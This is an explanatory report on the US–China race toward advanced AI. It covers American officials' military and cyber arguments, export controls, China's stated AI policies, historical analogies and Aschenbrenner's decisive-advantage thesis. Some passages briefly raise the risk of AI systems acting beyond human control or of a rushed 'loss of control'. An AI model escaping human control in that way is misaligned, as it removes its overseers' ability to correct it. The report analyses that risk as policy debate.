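# The urgency to reach advanced AI before China: military and cyber motives, safety margins and export controls

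## The argument for getting there first, and who makes it

Many American officials believe that the United States must develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) before China does, because the first country to do so will gain a military and cyber advantage that the other cannot undo. Under presidents of both parties, this view has shaped American policy on computer chips since 2022, and more recently on data centres and AI regulation. President Trump expressed it at a White House press conference on 20 November 2026, just after returning from a summit in China with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters, according to the White House summary in The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers in other* (2026) reports that he put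 the United States first in AI and China second, and added that "there really is no third place".

### Super intelligence, frontier models and chips

SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of the older terms in everything they write except statutes. The stated purpose of the order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints in full, was to adopt a name that matches what the systems can do. Hindustan Times attributed the change to bad publicity. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Ten days before the order, Trump had asked his social media followers to choose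 between "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence, according to Salon's *Trump thinks AI needs its own "Force" now* (2026).

The new name makes official statements harder to interpret. Superintelligence ordinarily means a theoretical stage at which machines surpass people in every intellectual domain, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains. Trump's order instead uses, for now, the definition of AI already in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Under that definition, a program that recommends films counts as SI. "Whoever wins SI" could therefore mean the country with the strongest AI industry, or the first country to build a machine more capable than any person. The claim about military advantage is far more plausible under the second reading. The order gave the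 President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition closer to what the newest systems can do.

Advanced AI is a more neutral name for the goal. It covers systems that match or exceed people across most intellectual work, which other writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI) or, where the systems go far beyond people, superintelligence. The closest systems today are frontier models, which are among the most capable models at a given date. A model is a very large collection of numbers. Its developer trains it by adjusting those numbers over an enormous number of attempts at predicting text or completing tasks, until the results improve. Training a model and running it for users both take a great deal of compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply in data centres. A developer with more compute can usually train a more capable model and run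 more copies of it. Chips are physical goods from a small number of suppliers, so a government can count them, tax them or stop them at a border much more easily than it can control ideas.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI build leading American models, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among the main Chinese developers. Trump claimed at his November press conference that the United States is ten years ahead of China in chipmaking, according to *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* (Rainey, 2026). He gave no basis for the number, and Nvidia, an American company that designs some of the most advanced chips, relies heavily on factories in Taiwan to make them. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford AI Index figures in Mediafax's *Trump îi critică pe cei care se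 opun centrelor de date AI*, though the number of data centres is a poor measure of compute.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export controls, which require a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain countries, users or uses. The Pentagon buys and deploys military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has a leading role in both AI policy and economic relations with China. Since October 2026, a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence has been responsible for coordinating all this work.

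### The four premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The military premise: the first state with advanced AI gains a military advantage that its rivals cannot offset in time.
2. The cyber premise: the state with the best models can attack and defend computer systems before others can respond.
3. The rival premise: China is pursuing the same capability for the same purpose.
4. The delay premise: the American lead, meaning the time by which the best American models precede equally capable Chinese ones, is so short that slowing down for safety would forfeit it.
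5. The conclusion: speed is safer than caution, and the United States should develop advanced AI as fast as it can.

Bessent has come close to stating the whole argument in public. According to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*, he told an audience in Washington on 8 September 2026, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," and indicated that the large American defence budget would then fail to protect the country. This is a strong form of the military premise. He added the rival and delay premises in remarks quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

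Bessent did not explain how a lead in AI would make missile defences useless. One possible route is cyberattack. A model much better than any human team at finding software flaws might disable the radars, communications and command systems on which modern forces depend. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) raises the possibility that such attacks could neutralise even nuclear deterrents. Other possible routes are better weapons design and planning faster than an opponent can follow. The cyber and military premises are best kept apart because the evidence for each is different in kind. A model can find software flaws the day it is finished, but an army may need years to turn it into equipment, training and doctrine.

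The rival premise also has two parts, one about capability and one about purpose, and a person can accept the first while doubting the second. NDTV Profit reports that Victor Gao, vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" and that this is why it pushes for leadership in AI. He was describing an effort to deny dominance to others, but an American planner may reply that the effort looks much the same from outside whatever its motive.

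Either the military or the cyber premise would be enough to make being first valuable. The rival and delay premises are both necessary, because if China were not trying, the United States could take its time, and if the US lead were several years long, it could use some of that time for testing. Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not follow from them alone, because going faster has its own dangers. Going faster is safer only if the harm it prevents (the reduction in the chance that China comes first, times the damage that would do) is greater than the harm it adds (the increase in the chance of a serious accident or loss of control, times the damage from that).

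Bessent argued for getting there first in a speech to the Economic Club of New York on 23 June 2026. He said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). According to a fuller Chinese account, 凤凰网's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), he ranked that risk above worries about safety and unemployment. He also gave a diplomatic reason for staying ahead, saying that China is willing to talk about AI because the United States leads. The ranking is a judgement, and he offered no estimates of the risks to support it.

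### How the argument became policy

Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, laid the groundwork for this argument in a speech in Washington on 16 September 2022. Until then, American export controls had followed what he called a sliding scale, which required the country to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. Sullivan abandoned that standard and said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies on which many others depend, such as advanced logic and memory chips. The sliding scale had allowed China to advance as long as the United States did too, but under Sullivan's standard any Chinese progress in these chips counts as a loss. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department issued its first broad controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China.

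Sullivan asserted the rival premise in a general form, describing a competitor determined to overtake American technological leadership and willing to spend almost without limit. He also asserted a mild version of the military premise. He considered leadership in these technologies a matter of national security, and he thought the controls then in force against Russia showed how such measures could wear down an adversary's forces over time. But he did not claim that one breakthrough would settle the contest, and his argument did not involve AGI. He did not need the delay premise either, because his case for a larger lead concerned how fast China could move, not whether American developers should slow down for safety.

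The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body whose twelve members are appointed by congressional leaders of both parties, went much further in November 2024. The top recommendation in its annual report, quoted by AI Frontiers, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners used AGI to mean systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. They proposed multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies involved, which moves a project to the front of the queue.

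The Commission's case rests mostly on a comparison with the atomic bomb. Accepting that comparison means accepting the military premise, because the bomb gave its first owner a weapon that nobody else had for four years. The word "racing" likewise assumes a rival. The recommendation also assumes the delay premise, since it neither estimates the American lead nor explains what a slower programme would lose. It does not mention the cyber premise. Meanwhile, private investors were promising more than the Manhattan Project had cost, which AI Frontiers puts at about $30 billion after inflation. The investors in Stargate, a data-centre venture that Trump backed the day after he took office in January 2025, promised between $100 billion and $500 billion.

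Trump launched America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 at an event called "Winning the AI Race". He told the audience he was there to "reassert the future, which belongs to America" (Hendrix, 2025, *Transcript*). The plan contains over 90 federal measures to speed up innovation, build AI infrastructure in the United States and strengthen American leadership abroad, according to a White House fact sheet reported in Russian in 1news.az's *Белый дом*. Its introduction opens by describing a race for global dominance in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap "economic and military benefits". The same sentence appears on the government's AI website, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "security" in place of "military".

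Sullivan wanted a lead in basic technologies and the Commission wanted to reach AGI first, but the plan's goal is the largest ecosystem, which includes chips, data centres, models and the customers who depend on them. A country could achieve that by selling more than its competitor, without being first to any particular capability. The plan asserts the rival premise outright. It also asserts military benefits, in a single phrase, but does not explain why they should go to the largest ecosystem. Its cyber proposals are mainly defensive: companies and agencies would share warnings about threats, and the government would test frontier models for the help they might give attackers. The plan assumes the delay premise. It proposes removing rules that hold developers back, on the ground that AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy" at such an early stage, but does not estimate how much any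 rule would reduce the lead. It does address safety, calling for research into how models work internally and how people can keep control of them.

### Speeding up and slowing down

Anyone who accepts the argument can act on it by speeding up American development or slowing down China's. Measures to speed up American development include quicker permits and more electricity for data centres, lighter regulation and government purchases. The main tools for slowing China down are the export controls on chips, which BIS extended on 16 November 2026 to cover some data centres outside China that serve Chinese companies. A newer concern is distillation, the training of one model on the answers of a more capable one. The Straits Times reports that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens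 (the small units of text that models process) from American frontier models.

Governments usually do both at once. In the last months of Biden's presidency, AI Frontiers notes, BIS issued new controls on chips and models and Biden ordered federal agencies to speed up the building of AI infrastructure. On 20 November 2026, Trump threatened to put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, "because China will take all of them". This threat is harder to classify. Keeping the data centres at home might deny compute to Chinese developers who now rent it in third countries, but it might also hinder the American companies, which often need foreign sites for reliability, speed and compliance with local law, as Ina Fried of Axios points out in Bragg (2026), *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*. Trump had not yet discussed the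 idea with his officials, and Congress holds the power to impose federal taxes.

The two approaches have quite different effects on safety. If export controls hold China back, American developers could in principle spend the extra time on testing. But if they get their lead by rushing, they have already skipped testing and can recover that time only by stopping later, which the delay premise rules out.

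### Supporters and critics

The argument has supporters in both parties. At an event on export controls in June 2026, Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks presented the contest as a bipartisan issue, according to *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026). Both men are Republicans, so Sullivan's speech and Biden's controls are better evidence of bipartisan support than their statements. Banks also called the competition a "moral race". This adds to the four premises the claim that it matters which kind of government holds the power AI confers, whatever the exact size of the military advantage.

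There is less agreement outside national security circles. Salon reported in September 2026 that Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year halt to new data centres in his state and slower AI development while the government works out safeguards. Voters favoured limits in 52 of 53 ballot measures on data centres through November 2026, according to the Ballotpedia count in Bragg's article. Officials have used the argument about China against this opposition. Trump has claimed that China could not be happier about the movement against data centres, and The Straits Times interpreted Bessent's September remarks as aimed at people who object to the projects near their homes. The officials' claims could be true even though they are convenient, but speeches meant to win over reluctant voters are a poor source of careful statements of the premises.

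Some of the people building advanced AI are on both sides of the argument. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written of an "eternal 1991", a lasting advantage for the United States and its allies like the one they had after the Soviet Union fell. But in September 2026 he called for developers to pace their work on new models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

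The main critics dispute different steps of the argument. The research group Convergence Analysis, whose report is the basis of the AI Frontiers essay, grants the military premise for the sake of argument but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), take the competition with China seriously but oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has questioned since 2018 whether governments and companies should talk about a race at all.

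## What counts as a race, and whether China is in the same one

A race, in the strict sense, needs rivals, a shared goal, and a prize for whoever reaches it first. People often forget the prize. Roald Amundsen and Robert Scott both wanted to be the first to reach the South Pole, and when Scott arrived in January 1912, five weeks after Amundsen, that honour was gone. Rivals are not in a race in this sense, however hard they try, if arriving a month late is worth almost as much as arriving first.

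An arms race usually fails this test because it has no finish line. Two or more states build up their forces in response to each other, and each cares about its strength relative to its rival's. Britain and Germany built battleships against each other before the First World War, but neither could have won by reaching a certain number of ships. An arms race stops when the states agree to stop, when one of them can no longer pay, or when they go to war. Until then, a state that falls behind one year may recover the next. Ordinary commercial competition is even less like a race, since several companies can make money at once and a company that isn't first can often do well, as Google did despite being far from the first search engine.

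Different parts of AI fit each of the three descriptions. Selling chatbots and coding tools is commercial competition, and putting AI into drones and command systems is an arms race. The attempt to build advanced AI can be a race in the strict sense only if the first to reach some level of capability gets something the second cannot.

American officials use the word "race" for all of these. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), points out that the White House compared the contest to the space race, which had a clear end on the Moon. Yet the AI Action Plan, whose stated goal is global dominance, expects the rewards to go to the country with the largest ecosystem, which mostly describes commercial competition. The paper also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was describing an arms race when he said of military AI that "speed wins" while ordering its integration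 into weapons and other systems. The distinction matters most for the delay premise. In an arms race, a country that spends three months on testing has somewhat weaker forces for a while, but in a strict race it may have lost for good. Bessent's warning that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins makes sense only for a strict race.

### The case against the race picture

Arbel and Tokson argue that no such contest exists, first because it has no finish line. They say that military AI capabilities keep accumulating and that new weapons have always spread to other states able to build them. A country could make a temporary lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson say officials should tell the public if this is what they mean by winning.

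Their second argument is that knowledge leaks. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Companies also learn from each other by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Arbel and Tokson expect espionage to spread knowledge too, because private data centres are easier to break into than the government vaults that hold nuclear secrets. They conclude that a leader who speeds up may also speed up the follower.

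This is a good argument against expecting a long lead, but even four months could matter a great deal if the military premise is true. Arbel and Tokson also concede that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the advantage rests on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. AI depends on both kinds of knowledge, since its ideas leak quickly but the ability to make its chips does not. The argument also affects the delay premise in a way its supporters tend to overlook. If Chinese developers rely partly on American discoveries, an American slowdown would slow them too, though by less as their own research improves.

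Arbel and Tokson think the economic case for racing is even weaker. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, which helps the first successful one keep its position. AI models show few of these network effects, and users switch between them for cost or convenience. They acknowledge strong arguments on both sides about whether lasting advantages will emerge. Their point counts more against the AI Action Plan's hopes for the largest ecosystem than against Bessent's fear, which is military.

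They consider an American lead about as valuable as a lead in any other major industry, and so something to weigh against safety in the ordinary way.

### What the winner does next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen accepts for the sake of argument that the United States will get to AGI first, by a year or two at most, and asks what happens next. China's leaders would see that AGI was possible, learn a good deal about how to build it, and start a crash programme. The American government would have perhaps a year to act. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories by hacking, seek a United Nations ban and enforce it with air strikes, share or license the technology to placate China, or simply enjoy a year of very fast economic growth until the Chinese systems arrive. Branwen doubts that any government would carry out the drastic options, and the mild ones would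 let China catch up. He doesn't count asking the AGI for a better idea as a plan, because its answer may well be an option that leaders have already refused.

A government could still use the year to repair its own software, strengthen its defences and negotiate from a better position. Bessent has claimed that China talks to the United States about AI because the United States is ahead. These are real benefits of being ahead in an arms race, and they would justify some effort and risk, but they are much smaller than "whoever wins wins" implies.

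Branwen's question also applies to China. If Washington could not turn a one-year lead into lasting dominance, Beijing might not be able to either, and in that case a Chinese lead would harm the United States without destroying it. Someone who finds a Chinese lead intolerable must believe either that China's leaders would use it more ruthlessly than American leaders, or that a year is enough to make the advantage permanent.

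### Self-improvement as a finish line

The best reason to think a year might be enough is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes how this idea shapes the argument in San Francisco and Washington that, if automating AI research is the decisive step, whoever does it first wins. It also reports that the leading laboratories have already begun to automate coding, the part of the work that most people expected to be automated first.

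The argument depends on progress speeding up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that capability could be measured on a single scale, that it doubled every four months in both countries, and that one country was three months ahead. The leader's systems would be about 1.7 times as capable (two to the power of three quarters), and that ratio would hold for as long as both countries kept up the pace. Now suppose that automated research cut the doubling time to a week. Three months is 13 weeks, so the leader would be 13 doublings ahead, or more than 8,000 times as capable. The lead would still be three months, but the leader might be able to do things that the follower could not understand, let alone stop.

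Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress will accelerate like this. Diminishing returns are normal in technology, and in AI so far each further step in performance has taken a multiple of the compute that the last one took. They expect hardware, factories and electricity to become the limits, and China is strong in some of these. (In 2024 China added roughly a third as much generating capacity as the entire American grid has. That is an enormous amount for one year, but Arbel and Tokson overstate it as more than the whole grid.) They also say that competitors would soon catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. This too depends on diminishing returns, because if two countries follow the same curve three months apart, the follower stays three months behind and closes the gap in capability only where the curve flattens.

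So whether there is a finish line depends on whether automated research speeds up progress more than the remaining problems slow it down. No experiment has settled this. Such a speedup is a serious enough possibility that a finish line can't be ruled out, but officials who speak of winning rarely mention that their argument depends on it. It would also make arriving first more dangerous, because people would have the least time to check the leader's systems when those systems were changing fastest.

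### What Beijing says it wants

A finish line would make AI worth racing for, but the argument for a race also assumes that China is pursuing the same capability for the same purpose. Chinese policy documents describe the government's aims fairly consistently, although a secret programme would not appear in them.

China's ambition to lead in AI predates the first broad American controls on AI chips by at least five years. In its 2017 plan for a new generation of AI, the State Council, China's cabinet, described AI as a new focus of international competition and set out to build a first-mover advantage. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can create one. Such talk may well have made matters worse, but it cannot be the origin of China's ambition.

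The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), usually known as AI Plus, is China's main AI policy today. It aims to spread the use of AI through industry, science, public services and government. According to the English summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, the government wants new AI applications, such as agents and intelligent devices, to pass 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 it wants China to be an "intelligent economy and society". These targets measure how widely people use AI and set no level of capability for the models. The Chinese academic Gong Ke told a panel, transcribed in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, that the document never mentions AGI, and that the government understands AGI's importance but puts more weight on adoption.

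The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress adopted in March 2026 and which guides policy until 2030, briefly mentions AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In the English of Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), the country will "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". The same passage encourages work on agents, on robots and other embodied AI, and on swarms of cooperating systems. Elsewhere, the plan lists a general intelligence system modelled on the brain among its brain science projects.

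Johanna Costigan, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), notes that the government's annual work report, published at the same time, leaves AGI out. She infers that Beijing regards AGI as worth pursuing but not urgent. She also argues that the Chinese term means "general-purpose" AI and so refers to the range of uses, whereas American definitions usually refer to human-like intelligence. The second point seems weak, because Xinhua, the state news agency, translated the term as "artificial general intelligence".

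Xi Jinping's speeches in 2026 follow the same pattern. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he called for AI to be a trusted tool that is "always under human control", according to the official transcript, *Full text* (Xi, 2026). He said its development should be a symphony of international cooperation rather than "a solo performance by a single country". He also asked how people are to get along with thinking machines, so he has evidently considered the larger possibilities. On 18 November he told business leaders in Shenzhen that China was a vast testing ground for new technology, citing factory and farm robots, self-driving vehicles and drone delivery.

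The next day Xi chaired a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders and recommended "the broad application of AI" as a source of growth. The Daily Jagran (2026) reports that Trump, at the same meeting, called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Their positions differ, but both men were speaking to foreign governments, and Xi has good reason to sound cooperative in front of countries he hopes will adopt Chinese models. The Five-Year Plan is better evidence of his priorities, because Chinese officials and companies have to act on it.

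Some Chinese companies have stated more ambitious goals than those in the government's documents. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, gave a keynote titled "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". According to the newsletter AI SnackBytes' *While US Is Chasing AGI, China is Building ASI (aka AI Plus)*, Alibaba was the first established Chinese technology giant to embrace these terms in public, and its shares soared. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI than its American counterpart does. However, DeepSeek and Alibaba are two of China's most important developers.

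### A bid for superintelligence or a drive for adoption

Analysts disagree about whether China is racing to beat the United States to AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the disagreement as a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic.

Believers can point to the statements by Liang and Wu and to the appearance of AGI in the Five-Year Plan. The plan also promises "extraordinary measures", as translated in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), to help China become a global leader in AI and other technologies. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in the DigiChina forum, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. He finds its language strikingly similar to the American plan's, with phrases about winning the "strategic initiative" and storming fortified positions. In the same forum, Paul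 Triolo of the Asia Society notes that the government will explore building ultra-large computing clusters. Clusters of that size would be useful for training frontier models, but they could also serve a great many users.

Sceptics point to the Chinese government's priorities. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of an escalating AGI race powerful but misleading, because Chinese strategy prioritises long-term development. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* similarly finds that the Five-Year Plan favours broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* lists several prominent Americans who see a lesson for the United States. Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu think AGI has distracted American companies while China concentrates on near-term applications, and Michael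 Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asks whether the United States is heading for the wrong finish line. Neither AI Plus nor the Five-Year Plan sets up a single national AGI project like the project that built China's first nuclear weapons.

The two sides' views are partly compatible, because a country can pursue both wide adoption of AI and frontier development. A factory robot or a coding agent works better with a better model, so a government that cares only about industry still has reason to support the most capable models its companies can build. The believers are also mainly describing what some companies want, while the sceptics are mainly describing what the state wants.

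China may emphasise adoption from preference or from necessity, and the documents are consistent with both. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, in the DigiChina forum, attributes much of the plan's computing policy to American export controls, which have forced China to get more work out of the chips it already has. Charles Sun of Yale argues that DeepSeek's strategy of giving away its models for anyone to run, and competing on efficiency, makes commercial sense when compute is scarce. If scarcity is the whole explanation, China's priorities could change as soon as chips became plentiful, and today's modest language would be a poor guide to its priorities in 2030. A genuine preference for adoption should persist even if the chip supply improves.

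The evidence on military purpose is also mixed. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the Five-Year Plan prioritises the Chinese army's move towards "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. But the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection with the military. These accounts are compatible, because an army can use a laboratory's models without owning the laboratory, especially if the models are published. China is putting AI into drones and command networks, as is the United States. That is expected in an arms race, but it does not show that Beijing thinks one breakthrough will decide everything.

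The public evidence supports half of the rival premise. China wants to lead in AI, some of its best companies are aiming at AGI or beyond, and nothing suggests that they would stop because American companies did. But nobody has shown that the Chinese state is pursuing superintelligence to dominate the United States. An American planner might still prepare for that possibility without claiming that it is already happening, since Beijing could keep a change of policy secret for some time.

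### Two earlier fears of coming second

The United States has twice expanded a weapons programme because it feared being second, and both times the rival was much further behind than Americans believed.

The Manhattan Project grew out of fear of a German bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that nuclear research could lead to extremely powerful bombs. The fear was reasonable, because Germany had some of the best physicists in the world. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the research continued on a small scale. The Americans did not know this. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies to investigate German nuclear research, found papers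 in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb.

The Manhattan Project continued after its original reason for hurrying, the threat of a German bomb, had gone. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 because there was no German bomb to deter, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test. Branwen argues that the project's leaders should have asked his question then, since an American bomb was certain to make the Soviet Union want one. He leaves out their strongest reason for continuing, the war with Japan. But he is right about the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949 with the help of a design that spies had passed on from Los Alamos. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites the four-year American monopoly as a reason to doubt that anyone could keep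 AGI to themselves.

The comparison with AI fails in an important respect, because German progress was hidden and largely imaginary, while Chinese companies release models that anyone can test. The United States therefore has a real rival this time. The bomb project also had a clear finish line, a device that exploded, and the government could have ended the project with an order. American AI companies have their own customers and investors, and they would keep going if China dropped out. The danger of fear outlasting its cause is therefore, if anything, greater now than it was in 1944.

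The "missile gap" began with the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to the United States, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1958 American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but the flights were secret, so he could not use the pictures to defend himself. Satellite photographs eventually showed that the United States was ahead, and in September 1961 the analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers.

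Kennedy's government nevertheless continued a large build-up, which ended with 1,000 Minuteman missiles in American silos, and the Soviet Union matched it by the end of the decade. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state acts to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and responds, and both end up less secure. Arbel and Tokson fear the same will happen with AI. Foreign officials may also take boasts at face value, whether from Khrushchev trying to impress Washington or from a chief executive who announces a roadmap to superintelligence to impress investors.

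In the 1950s, though, Americans believed they were behind, whereas most officials today say that the United States leads and may lose its place. Missiles are also much easier to count than AI capabilities are to measure. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not show how good the models inside it are, and outsiders cannot test a model that its developer has not released. Analysts in 1961 could correct their mistake because it was about the number of missiles, but much of the disagreement over China is about what its leaders intend to do with advanced AI, which they may not have decided.

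## Whether the first to advanced AI would gain a decisive military advantage

Bessent's warning that American defence spending would be worthless if China won the AI race assumes that the winner would gain a degree of superiority that hardly any state has ever had. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state has one when its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", according to the book's definition as cited by Mateusz, a researcher writing for Convergence Analysis. Officials more often say that AI will transform warfare, a claim that can mean several different things.

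The most modest claim is that AI improves existing forces. Software can help an analyst review more satellite images, or let a drone find its target after the enemy jams its radio link. To benefit, an army needs to buy the software, connect it to its sensors and weapons, and train people to use it, but it doesn't need the best model in the world.

A bolder claim is that AI speeds up weapons research. This would require AI systems that can do much of the work of scientists and engineers, as well as laboratories, test ranges and factories that can keep up with them.

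To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader in AI would need new weapons that can defeat everything its rival has, including nuclear weapons, and enough of them ready before the rival catches up or attacks. Radar and the aircraft carrier transformed warfare, but neither allowed one country to dominate the world. Evidence that AI improves armies is therefore only weak evidence that it would make one of them unbeatable.

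Mitre (2025) of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, draws a similar distinction in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not reply in kind. He treated a gradual shift in the balance of power as a separate problem, and said the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than making the breakthrough first. His other three problems, which a country could still face after winning the race, were amateurs who learn to build dangerous weapons, AI systems that act beyond human control, and instability caused by the race itself.

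### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a decisive advantage in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. He argues that once AI systems can improve themselves into superintelligence, a country could run billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones. If it set them to work on weapons, he expects they would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to going from horses and rifles to tank armies in a couple of years, to nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth aircraft soon after that. Robots would also take over factory work, so the leading country could make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

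Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, dug into prepared positions, and it roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks. The coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust. It won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000.

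From this he concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq. He thinks such a lead would probably defeat nuclear deterrents too. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the weapons, and cheap interceptors would shoot down whatever was left. If AI improved itself very quickly, he thinks even a few months' lead might be enough, because the first superintelligent systems could shut down a rival's forces by hacking before anyone had built new weapons. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down.

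The argument depends heavily on the rate of progress. If a century of progress happened in a decade, a lead of two or three years would equal the technological gap of 20 to 30 years in the Gulf War. A one-year lead would equal only about ten years, and a three-month lead two and a half. For three months to equal 20 years, military technology would have to advance 80 times as fast as it did in the last century. Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of months therefore requires much faster progress than his claim about a lead of years, and it rests almost entirely on hacking and a very rapid takeoff in AI research.

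### From a design to a working army

The coalition's lead over Iraq was in equipment that its soldiers already had and knew how to use. The F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, and the M1 tank entered service in 1980. By 1991 American forces had spent about a decade buying these weapons, finding their faults and training with them. They also had more than five months to assemble in Saudi Arabia without being attacked by Iraq, and they bombed the Iraqi army for over five weeks before the ground attack. A country whose AI had just produced excellent weapon designs would still have to build the weapons, find their faults, train soldiers to use them and deploy them.

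The result also depended on more than technology. Political scientist Stephen Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) argued that the coalition's weapons were so destructive because Iraqi troops made basic mistakes, such as digging poor positions and failing to post lookouts. A better-trained enemy with the same equipment would have lost fewer tanks. Even this victory left Saddam Hussein in power for another 12 years.

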